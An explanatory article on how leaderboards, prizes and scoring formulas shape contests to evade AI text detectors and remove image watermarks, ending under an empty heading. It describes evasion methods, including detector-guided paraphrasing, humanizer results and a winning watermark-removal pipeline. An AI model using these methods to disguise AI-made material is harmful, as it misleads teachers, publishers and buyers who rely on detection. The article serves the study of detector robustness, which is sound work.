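# Incentive effects of leaderboards in contests to evade AI detectors

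## Detectors, evasion contests and leaderboards

An AI detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that AI made a text, image or recording. Teachers run detectors on student essays, publishers on manuscripts, and online shops on product reviews. Evasion means changing AI-made material, or producing it differently, so that a detector classifies it as human-made. Companies sell tools called "humanizers" that rewrite AI text for this purpose.

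Organisers can test how well AI detectors hold up by running a contest in which many people attack detectors or build ones that withstand attack. They publish a leaderboard, a ranking of participants by score, usually while the contest is still running. Contests to attack detectors are a form of crowd red-teaming, in which many outside people search for failures of an AI system. Participants use the leaderboard to work out which changes raised their score, then spend more time on similar changes. The choice of score, prize and feedback therefore affects which attacks the organisers see. Researchers have done very few experiments on leaderboards in detector contests, so much of the evidence about incentives comes from other kinds of contest and from theory.

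### From score to verdict

A text detector usually takes a single text as input, without drafts or information about the writer. It returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the text is more likely AI-made. Many detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Others, such as the free programs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, compute how predictable the wording is to a language model. A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that an AI developer has built into its model's output, so it separates marked items from unmarked ones. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the newest general-purpose chatbots match specialised detectors when given a single plain prompt.

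To get a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold. The detector then flags every item that scores at or above it. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made or unmarked items that it wrongly flags. In the notation of Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, s is the score, τ the threshold, and y is 1 for an AI-made text and 0 for a human one:

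- detection rate = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 1]
- false positive rate = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0]

Suppose the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The detector still flags everything that scored above 0.8, and now also flags items between 0.5 and 0.8, including human-made ones. So neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can fall, and normally both rise. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that any detector that judges a single text on its own, however good, must trade off catching AI text against accusing innocent writers. A university that fears false accusations will want a high threshold, while a site overwhelmed by fake reviews may prefer a low one.

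Real detectors often give few texts scores in the middle of the scale, so moderate changes to the threshold can matter less than one might expect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the threshold for the commercial detector Pangram from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.8%. How a study treats intermediate labels can matter more. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero label some texts "mixed", and GPTZero adds a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays rose about tenfold when the analysis counted mixed labels as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

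### A worked example

Take ten AI-made and ten human-made texts with the following invented scores.

- AI-made: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3
- Human-made: 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

| Threshold | AI-made texts flagged | Detection rate | Human-made texts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
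| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

All four rows describe the same detector, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate next to it. Testers often fix the false positive rate and then compare detection rates. With false positives capped at 10%, this detector catches 80% of the AI-made texts. Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap, and recommend it because the same score can mean different things on different detectors.

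AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random AI-made item above a random human-made one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten texts of each kind make 100 pairs. Five AI-made texts outscore the human text at 0.8, eight outscore the one at 0.6, nine outscore the one at 0.4, and all ten outscore each of the remaining seven. The detector therefore ranks 5 + 8 + 9 + 70 = 92 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

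The Brier score treats the detector's scores as probabilities and measures how far they are from the truth. It is the average, over all texts, of the squared difference between the detector's score and the right answer (1 for AI-made, 0 for human-made). An AI-made text at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while the human text at 0.8 adds 0.64. The squared errors total 1.06 for the AI-made texts and 1.29 for the human ones, so the Brier score for all 20 texts is 2.35 divided by 20, or about 0.12. Lower is better, and a detector that gave every text 0.5 would get 0.25. Some contests report one minus the Brier score, 0.88 in this case, so that a higher number is better on every measure.

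A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If all twenty scores are halved, their order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.92. But no text reaches the 0.5 threshold any more, so the detection rate drops from 90% to zero. The Brier score also worsens, to 0.22. *StylOch at PAN* (2025) describes a milder case in a real contest entry. On texts that other participants had disguised, the detector kept an AUC of 0.884, but one minus its Brier score was 0.749, almost exactly what a constant answer of 0.5 would have scored. The detector still ranked most AI texts above most human ones, but its scores were of little use as probabilities.

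### Who competes against whom

Detector contests differ in which side can change its methods during the contest. In one common structure, the leaderboard ranks attackers who compete against fixed detectors, which stay the same throughout the contest. Participants submit AI-made items that they have altered or produced in some special way. The organisers run the detectors on each submission and calculate how often it escapes detection, sometimes as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated count, such as attempts, participants or targets. They also need some check on quality or meaning, since otherwise a participant could evade the detector by submitting an unrelated page of human writing.

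Public leaderboards for humanizers work much like this, except that the organisers run the tools themselves. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes one called the AI Humanizer Benchmark. Every month it runs 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business e-mails and news articles, through 11 commercial humanizers. Seven commercial detectors then estimate the probability that a human wrote each rewrite. In October 2026 the average probability ranged from 0.13 for the least evasive tool to 0.96 for the most evasive. The benchmark also publishes how closely each rewrite matches the general meaning of its source, but not whether it keeps the names and figures.

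Some contests reverse the roles, with detector builders competing against a fixed set of attacks. One is the detection task at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, participants get a text that may be disguised and have to decide whether a human or an AI wrote it. The organisers created some of the disguise by instructing their language models to change their style. Teams submit working software instead of a list of answers, and the organisers provide simple baseline detectors for comparison. The RAID benchmark, a large collection of human and AI texts, also tests detectors against ready-made attacks, including paraphrasing and altered characters.

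The leaderboard in such a contest ranks detectors, often by a blend of measures. *Unibuc* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, lists the five that PAN averaged in its 2025 edition: AUC, one minus the Brier score, a form of accuracy called C@1, and two versions of the F-measure, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are AI-made. A score of exactly 0.5 counts as declining to answer. C@1 credits such a text with the average accuracy of the remaining answers, so a detector loses less by abstaining on a hard text than by getting it wrong. The organisers then averaged across the separate collections of texts, which gave a small collection the same weight as a large one.

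PAN's task is half of a larger contest. Participants in ELOQUENT, a partner competition, submit disguised texts to break the detectors that PAN's participants build, as *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains. Builders gain when their detectors classify these texts correctly, and attackers gain when the detectors get them wrong. Building has been far more popular than attacking, with 30 detector submissions and four attack submissions in the first year, according to Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024). *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that only one of those four attacks did better than unmodified GPT-3.5 output.

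Detectors had an easier task that year because they received two texts, one human and one AI-made, and had to say which was which. Since 2025 they have had to judge a single text with nothing to compare it to. A score in a two-sided contest also depends on the other entrants, since the same attack scores higher against weaker detectors. The US standards agency NIST has run evaluations with the same two roles. In contests with several rounds, builders may also retrain or adjust a detector after seeing attacks on it, producing an updated detector.

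### Test sets, submission limits and knowledge of the detector

Organisers can partly control how much participants learn during a contest. A common method is to divide the test items into a public set, which produces the scores displayed during the contest, and a private set of hidden items, which decides the final ranking. Even the public items may be hidden from participants, who then see only their scores on them. At PAN in 2025, the StylOch team could try its detector on a labelled set and on another set that it could not view. The final ranking also used the disguised texts from ELOQUENT.

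The division guards against overfitting, which here means raising a score by exploiting peculiarities of one test set or one detector, so that the gain disappears elsewhere. Submission limits, such as a few entries a day, serve the same purpose, because every scored submission reveals a little about the items or the detector. With unlimited tries, an attacker could change one sentence at a time, check the total score, and keep the changes that raised it.

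How much an attacker knows about the detector matters at least as much. At one extreme, the attacker has the program and all its internal parameters (a white-box attack). More often, the attacker can only submit items and see either a score or only a verdict (a black-box attack). A score is much more helpful. If a rewrite lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the text still fails at a threshold of 0.5, but the attacker learns that the change helped, which they could not learn from a verdict alone. Wang and colleagues cite research in which paraphrasing guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors, whereas plain paraphrasing sometimes made text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag.

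An attacker with no access to the target detector has to practise on another one and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on detectors it was not developed against. Commercial detectors offer partial access. Anyone can pay to query them, but Jabarian and Imas note that the companies do not disclose their internal thresholds.

### How accurate text detectors were in 2025 and 2026

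The figures below come from tests that researchers ran on commercial text detectors, without contestants or prizes. These detectors have improved a good deal since 2023, when none of the 14 tools in an often-cited test reached 80% accuracy.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four AI models write matching ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.AI also rarely flagged human writing, but missed as much as 37% of the text from one model. At the same threshold, an older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

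The newest large test, which Desai and colleagues published on December 1, 2026, supports the same conclusion. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 English human ones. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97%, with one false positive. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, so the test of that product is not fully independent. Smaller studies had similar results for human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero among 200 human texts, and Karr and colleagues found none among 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But finding no false positives in a small sample is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5% with none in 200 texts, compared with about 0.03% with none in 9,687.

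Detectors' accuracy on text altered to avoid detection is much less settled. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram still performed well after a humanizer called StealthGPT had rewritten the AI passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that the best of three detectors recognised 71% of humanized text from DeepSeek, and GPTZero recognised 52%. Detectors did far worse in 2026, when Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite the old abstracts or write new ones from the articles, then ran the output through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. Pangram 3.2 missed 98.5% of the humanized abstracts and GPTZero missed 96.0%.

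Oddly, the tool listed as undetectable-ai was the least evasive of the 11 on the October 2026 humanizer leaderboard, with an average human probability of 0.13. The two tests used different texts and different sets of detectors, and possibly different versions and settings of the humanizer, so the gap is hard to explain. It is at least a reason not to quote a single evasion rate for a tool or a detector.

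Free research detectors did badly even on text that hadn't been humanized. Wang and colleagues had recent AI models rewrite US government texts in a stereotypically machine-like style, then tested whether detectors could tell the rewrites from the human originals. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs below 0.4, which is worse than chance, because they tended to score the originals as more likely to be AI-written.

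Vendors also publish their own figures, from tests they choose themselves. Pangram's *AI Detector* page advertises accuracy above 99.9%. Turnitin, whose detector is common in universities, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, a figure that *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) repeats. GPTZero disputes its result in the Jabarian and Imas study. Its *AI Research* page says the researchers read the wrong field in the detector's output, and that the company's rerun on the same benchmark gave a detection rate of 99.3%, ahead of Pangram. GPTZero's *AI Detection* makes the fairer general point that vendors keep updating their detectors, so a test result means little unless it names the version.

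## How ranks and prizes affect effort

Organisers can pay participants for each success or according to their rank. If an organiser with $10,000 pays $100 for every AI-made text that gets past a detector, a participant who can produce another such text for $60 worth of time will do so, whatever the others do. If the whole $10,000 instead goes to whoever has the most successes at the deadline, one more success is worth a great deal to someone tied for first place and almost nothing to someone 50 behind. Paying by rank also fixes the organiser's costs, whereas payments per success can use up the budget in a day if the detector turns out to be weak.

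The evidence below comes from theory and from contests in programming, prediction and logo design. None of it involves people attacking AI detectors, and none comes from an experiment in which only some red-teamers could see a leaderboard.

### The standard contest model

Economists often start from a model by Gordon Tullock, in which each participant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. Measure effort in money, and let V be the prize, x one participant's spending and R the combined spending of the others. Then:

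expected profit = V × x / (x + R) − x

Spending a little more raises the chance of winning, but by less and less as x grows. A participant therefore keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize money, which happens when V × R / (x + R)² = 1. If there are n equally able participants, they all spend the same amount, so R is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives x = (n − 1)V/n². For a prize of $10,000:

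| Participants | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

As the number of participants grows, each one puts in less effort, while the total rises towards the value of the prize. Ten participants who each put in $900 worth of time contribute $9,000 in total, and 100 who each put in $99 worth contribute $9,900. The two groups could produce very different work, though. Someone who puts in $900 worth of time might write a program that searches for weaknesses in a detector, while someone who puts in $99 worth will probably try a few rewrites by hand.

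The model leaves out differences in skill. It also leaves out reputation, enjoyment and learning, which can matter more than the money. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Only about a third of its regular algorithm contests paid cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance between the paid and unpaid contests. Participants also wanted a high public rating, and Google, Facebook and other employers encouraged some applicants to get one.

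On Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, participants may together spend more than the prize. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, estimated costs for 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,500. In most of them, the estimated total cost of submissions exceeded the prize, which cannot happen in Tullock's model. The estimate is probably too high, because it multiplies the number of submissions by the average cost of a possible submission, while in Lemus and Marshall's model people submit only when the cost turns out to be low enough.

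### What happens when more rivals enter

TopCoder's contests allow a fairly direct test of the prediction that people try less hard against more rivals. The company divides participants into groups of up to 20, gives every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and scores the programs automatically. Cash prizes depend on rank within the group. Most groups had 15 to 20 members, partly because some people who signed up did not appear. This variation let Boudreau and colleagues compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for skill. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 group-problem pairs.

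Each added competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would therefore lower it by about 23 points, or 8% of the average score of 283. Tullock's formula predicts a 24% drop in individual spending for the same change. The direction matches, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, since a score doesn't measure effort and everyone had the same 75 minutes. The drop per added competitor was about as large in contests without cash prizes (5.7 points), so people seem to respond to the competition for rank itself.

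The best score in each group hardly changed as competitors joined, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with an unusually good solution, which roughly made up for the lower effort. But each added competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single field of knowledge, such as geometry, and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several fields. The average score on those combined problems still fell. Boudreau and colleagues think the top score rose because nobody knows in advance which approach to a combined problem will work, so it helps to have many people trying different ones.

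If that carries over to detector contests, a large crowd is more useful to an organiser who wants one new kind of attack than to one who wants each participant to apply familiar methods carefully.

The effect of competition also varies with skill. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a theoretical paper, offers an explanation. With more entrants, a strong participant's best rival is likely to be better, so the strong participant has to work harder to win. A weak participant, already unlikely to win, has even less reason to try.

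### What a visible ranking adds

Without a leaderboard, participants have to guess how good a score they need to win. In Lemus and Marshall's model, they keep submitting until their score seems likely to win, then stop. A leaderboard shows them how their score compares with others, which can raise or lower effort. Someone with a decent score may find that it is not enough and keep going, while someone far behind may see that they cannot win and quit.

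The Kaggle data show signs of both. For each standard deviation that a team's score was below the leader's, the chance that a submission was the team's last rose by 2.8 percentage points. This is a large effect, since only about 6% of all submissions were a team's last, but it was close to zero among teams that scored in the top quarter. Similarly, when a new entry raised the top score by more than a trivial amount, submissions from most teams fell by about 4%, but submissions from teams that went on to finish in the top ten rose by about 5%. Grouping teams by their final rank exaggerates this contrast, because a team that gives up early is less likely to finish in the top ten.

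Every Kaggle contest in the data had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall simulated what would have happened without one. They estimate that leaderboards increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. The extra submissions came mainly from stronger participants. In about a fifth of the contests, the simulated best score was lower with a leaderboard than without.

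They also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 220 students to 44 contests of five people each. The task was to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function, and the most accurate student in each contest after ten days won a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. About the same number of students took part in both halves (3.5 and 3.2 per contest), but those with a leaderboard made far more submissions. The reported averages imply about 39 submissions per contest with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best score was also 0.057 higher with a leaderboard, against an overall average of 0.192.

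This is strong evidence that feedback raises effort in a small contest, but weaker evidence that rankings do. Lemus and Marshall describe the contests without a leaderboard as giving students no feedback, so the students apparently couldn't see even their own scores. Some or all of the difference could come from learning how well one's own attempts had worked. That matters for detector contests, where attackers can already learn from a private score which rewrites are worth pursuing. The simulation does separate the effect of rankings from that of private scores, because its participants always see their own scores, but it assumes, among other things, that people don't get better with practice.

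### When people submit

Lemus and Marshall found that Kaggle contests receive more submissions towards the end, with about 6% arriving in the first tenth of the contest and about 20% in the last tenth. New teams kept joining at a steady rate, so more teams were active near the deadline, but individual teams did not submit faster.

Lemus and Marshall found no evidence that teams hide very good entries until the last day to keep their strongest rivals from responding. Entries that raised the top score arrived at an even rate over the last three quarters of the contest. This may be partly because teams don't know how good an entry is until Kaggle has scored it. Attackers in a detector contest may know this before they submit. If the detector is a free program such as Binoculars, they can test rewrites at home and wait until the final hour to submit one that works. For most of the contest, the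 public ranking would then understate how vulnerable the detector is.

A single prize at the end can also discourage people from starting early, since rivals still have weeks to overtake them. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) examines what happens when organisers award part of the money earlier. In a hypothetical $10,000 contest, suppose one attempt costs $600 and has a 5% chance of winning at the end. The attempt is worth $500, so nobody makes it. If $3,000 goes to the leader at half-time and $7,000 to the final winner, and the same attempt has a 20% chance of leading at half-time, its value becomes $600 + $350 = $950, so it is worth making. After half-time, though, a new attempt with a 5% chance at the remaining $7,000 is worth only $350, and effort stops. The early prize therefore encourages early effort but weakens the incentive to keep trying after half-time.

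In simulations based on the same 57 Kaggle contests, the trade was usually worthwhile. With well-chosen interim prizes, organisers could get the same best score for about half the prize money. The best design gave one prize to the first participant to pass a target score and another to the final leader. Lemus and Marshall then tested the idea on students in groups of up to five. Some groups competed for a single final prize. In others, 30% of the money went either to the leader two days before the end or to the first person to pass the target score. The target-score design again outperformed a single final prize, by a larger margin than the model had predicted. An organiser of a detector contest could set a similar target, for instance by giving a prize to the first attack that evades a detector on half of a set of texts.

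Organisers can also vary when participants get feedback. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that total effort is highest when organisers hide all results during an early phase, then announce each success as soon as it happens. Participants keep working through the early phase because they don't know whether they have already succeeded. The prize works like a raffle in which early successes earn more tickets. This finding does not contradict the student experiment, which only compared constant feedback with none. The theory also concerns all-or-nothing successes, so it fits a contest to break a detector once better than a contest to raise a score bit by bit.

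### Small changes or new ideas

Competition affects which approaches people try as well as how hard they work. A participant who is behind has little to lose from a risky entry and could take the lead if it succeeds. A leader has more reason to make small, safe improvements.

Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, turns this into a model of logo design contests. A designer who has already submitted one entry can stop, submit a small variation (a tweak) or try something new. As in Tullock's model, the chance of winning is the designer's share of a total, here the total quality of all entries. Say the first entry has quality 1 and a tweak would have quality 1 as well. A new idea has a 40% chance of quality 3 and a 60% chance of quality one third. All of the designer's entries stay in the contest, and these invented numbers give the following chances of winning:

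| Total quality of rivals' entries | Stop | Tweak | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The tweak is slightly better than the new idea against weak competition but worse against stronger competition. When competition is very strong, the new idea adds only 1.3 percentage points to the chance of winning. With a $250 prize, that gain is worth about $3, so most designers would stop.

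Gross found this pattern in 122 real contests on a commercial website. The average contest offered $250, lasted eight days and attracted 96 designs from 33 people. Clients rated designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers saw their own ratings and the overall distribution of ratings, but not the ratings of individual rival designs. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how similar each new design was to the same designer's earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 1.

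Designers with a five-star rating submitted work that was 0.36 points more similar to their earlier designs than designers with low ratings or none. After their first five-star rating, they typically submitted a near copy. If a rival also had five stars, the effect shrank by about half. Designers were most likely to try something new when they had roughly a 50% chance of winning, which meant facing one rival of similar quality. When competition was severe, they mostly stopped. The study was not a randomised experiment, but clients gave ratings at irregular times, so Gross could compare designers who had seen a rating with others who had not seen it yet. Designers did not respond to ratings they had yet to receive, which makes it more likely that the ratings caused the change.

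In a detector contest, a tweak might mean changing a few more words in a rewrite that almost passed, while a new idea might mean a different method, such as having a model draft in one language and translate into another. An attacker who gets a high score early, with nobody close behind, has good reason to keep tweaking, so the organisers would see many versions of the same attack.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on how much more risk people take when they are behind. Gross cites research in which investment fund managers took more risk after a mid-year review showed them behind their peers. But in a study of weightlifting competitions by Genakos and Pagliero, which Gross also discusses, only athletes who were moderately behind attempted riskier lifts, and those far behind chose safer ones. Gross points out that in weightlifting, choices about risk are hard to separate from choices about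 effort.

Splitting the prize may not encourage originality. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Creativity Contest* summarises an experiment that divided a fixed sum into more prizes for employees' ideas. Each participant submitted more ideas, but the ideas were less novel and average effort fell.

### Secrecy and sabotage

Paying by rank gives participants a reason to keep their methods to themselves. If one attacker explains a trick and three rivals copy it, the attacker's chance of winning falls. With a fixed payment for each success, sharing doesn't reduce the attacker's earnings unless the organiser refuses to pay for duplicates. Rivals can also team up. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Teamwork in Contests*, find that stronger competition leads to more teams, though most Kaggle teams in the earlier data had a single member.

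Organisers can delay disclosure instead of preventing it. On TopCoder, participants write their programs in private, then have 15 minutes to read the programs of others in their group, when it is too late to copy them in that round. During this time, a participant gains 50 points for finding an input that makes a rival's program fail and loses 25 for a failed challenge.

Public progress can also make the leader a target. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA to reassemble shredded documents. A team from the University of California at San Diego had opened its puzzle to online volunteers, and it lost its lead after saboteurs wiped out its progress in repeated overnight attacks.

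Naroditskiy and colleagues analyse such attacks with a model of two competitors who know each other's progress and are close enough for sabotage to change the result. In the model, making sabotage more expensive doesn't reduce it. The weaker side attacks to get ahead, and the stronger side attacks only to cancel that out. As the cost rises, the stronger side becomes less willing to defend itself this way, so attacking becomes more attractive to the weaker side. If sabotage costs 20% of the prize, the weaker side attacks 20% of the time and the stronger side 80%. At a cost of 60%, the figures are 60% and 40%. The expected number of attacks is one in both cases, but the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 4% to 36%.

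The model has only two players, so it is a poor guide to a contest with hundreds of entrants. It is more useful for showing that organisers should limit the damage rivals can do to each other. Detector contests that accept private submissions already limit it fairly well, since participants can't alter one another's entries.

### When leaderboards raise effort and when they narrow it

Lemus and Marshall use the number of submissions as a rough indicator of diversity, and by that measure their results favour leaderboards. The logo contests show why the indicator can mislead, since a designer who submits ten near copies adds very little variety. A few teams can also make many of the submissions. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to detect radioactive material in simulated city streets, in which sixteen teams made nearly 1,000 submissions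 and the top four made between 100 and 250 each. A leaderboard can therefore raise total effort while the range of ideas narrows. An organiser who wants many kinds of attack may have to reward variety directly.

In Lemus and Marshall's simulations, leaderboards increased submissions most when an attempt took a lot of effort relative to the prize. Seeing the ranking helps participants judge whether another attempt is worthwhile, which matters less when attempts take almost no effort, because people then keep making them anyway. Leaderboards also increased submissions more when the scores of strong participants varied widely, because the leader then changed often and those behind still had a chance.

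This suggests that a leaderboard in a detector-evasion contest would raise effort most early on, when nobody knows what works and each serious attempt takes days. It would raise effort less once participants have programs that produce thousands of rewrites for a few dollars. Participants are more likely to be discouraged when one team is far ahead or when many strong teams compete for a single prize.

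Some detector contests struggle to attract attackers at all, as ELOQUENT did in its first year. The student experiment could not show whether a public leaderboard would draw people in, because the students signed up before they learned whether they would see a ranking. Among those who had signed up, the leaderboard had no clear effect on how many took part.

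## How the scoring formula selects the attacks

Ranks and prizes affect how hard participants work, and the scoring formula affects how they direct that effort. An attacker with limited time could get a few more items past the detector or make the altered items look better, and will usually choose whichever raises the score more. The best evidence comes from a detector contest to remove invisible watermarks from images. Contests involving malware, image generators and e-mail assistants show how other rules work, including rewards for variety.

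### A contest to remove watermarks

Erasing the Invisible (2024) was a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Participants received images with invisible watermarks, altered them and uploaded the results. The organisers scored each entry on how many images a watermark detector still flagged and how well the images had kept their quality. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, lists 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images.

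In the black-box track, attackers did not know which watermarking methods the organisers had used. In the other track, called beige-box, each image came with a label naming its method. According to the track descriptions of Erasing the Invisible, prizes totalled $5,100 in the black-box track and $1,900 in the beige-box track. The organisers considered the black-box track more realistic because companies usually keep their watermarking methods secret.

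*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team won both tracks. Each track had 300 images, and a team could query the leaderboard five times a day per track, which allowed 265 scored attempts per track over the 53-day submission phase. The average team made about nine submissions in total, so the limit probably held back only the most active teams.

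The detection score is the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For each watermarking method, the organisers ran the detector on 10,000 unmarked images and set the threshold so that it flagged about ten of them. An altered image counts as a success once the detector no longer flags it. Attackers gain nothing by weakening the watermark further, so some of their images may still contain traces that a detector with a lower threshold would catch.

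The quality score combines eight measures. Some compare the altered image with the original pixel by pixel. Others use neural networks to estimate whether two sets of images look alike, how attractive an image is, or whether it has visible flaws. The organisers put all eight on a common scale and weighted them. Lower numbers are better for the attacker on both scores, so the quality score can be read as quality loss.

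Erasing the Invisible's *Getting Started* page says that the two scores produce a "final composite score", but it gives no formula. The results fit a simple one very well:

total = √(detection² + quality loss²)

| Track | Team | Detection | Quality loss | Published total | Total from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | SHARIF | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
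| Black-box | UFL | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | SONY | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | SHARIF | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The square-root formula is an inference from the results, but a different rule would be unlikely to match all six totals to three decimal places. A plain average, for example, would give the beige-box winners 0.095 instead of 0.157.

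The total is the distance from the origin on a graph with detection on one axis and quality loss on the other. A perfect score is zero on both, so a good total requires both to be low. Someone who returned the images untouched would have no quality loss, but a detection score near 1 and therefore a total near 1. Replacing every image with a blank square would remove the watermarks but ruin the quality score.

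### Why the winners let more watermarks survive

Shamshad and colleagues built their beige-box entry in three stages and published the scores after each. They first used a neural network to rebuild the images without the watermark. They then adjusted each rebuilt image to look more like the watermarked one, and finally restored its colours and contrast. The detection scores after the three stages correspond to 7, 10 and 11 flagged images out of the track's 300.

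| After this stage | Images still flagged | Detection | Quality loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image | 7 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| Matching it to the original | 10 | 0.033 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| Restoring colour and contrast | 11 | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

The entry removed fewer watermarks at each step, but its total score improved. This was a sensible choice under the formula. After the first stage, removing all seven remaining watermarks without harming the images would have lowered the total only from 0.193 to 0.192. The team instead improved image quality, accepted three more flagged images, and lowered the total to 0.165.

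Squaring the two scores has this effect because the larger one dominates the sum. For small changes, an improvement in quality is worth Q/D times as much as an equal improvement in detection, where Q is the quality loss and D is the detection score. This ratio was 0.192/0.023, or about eight, after the first stage and 0.153/0.037, or about four, by the last. The relative value of the two improvements therefore depends on an entry's current scores. For a team with a detection score of 0.5 and a quality loss of 0.1, removing watermarks would be worth five times as much as an equal improvement in quality.

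A different formula could have led to a different entry. If only detection had counted, the team would have had no reason to go beyond the first stage. If the organisers had added the quality loss to three times the detection score, the three stages would have scored 0.261, 0.260 and 0.264, so restoring the colours would have made the entry worse. An organiser who mainly cares whether watermarks survive might prefer this rule, while one who worries about pirated stock photos, which are worthless unless they look good, might be happy with the original.

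The formula affected what the winning entry looked like, but it did not decide who won. In both tracks, the top three teams come in the same order on detection, quality loss and total, so any rule that gave some weight to each score would have ranked them the same way. The first and last stages also differ by only four images, so it would be a mistake to read much into the exact detection scores.

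Shamshad and colleagues say that restoring the colours did not bring the watermark back, although the detector flagged about one more image afterwards. The larger increase in detections came from the previous step, which pulled each rebuilt image towards a version that still contained the watermark and so brought some of it back.

One method that the team gave up on repeatedly broke down and rebuilt each image. It removed most visible traces of the watermark but washed out textures and lost fine detail. A contest that scored only removal might have rewarded it. Another abandoned method produced coherent, attractive images in which the watermark mostly survived, and it might have done well if the contest had scored only appearance.

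Some harmless changes lost points because of how the organisers measured quality. For one kind of watermark, the winners shifted the image slightly to one side, which a viewer would hardly notice. The pixels no longer lined up with the original, so the pixel-by-pixel measures dropped sharply, while a measure of overall appearance stayed good. If the quality score had consisted entirely of pixel comparisons, the team might have avoided this attack, and the organisers might not have learned that it worked.

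### The test images and the judges

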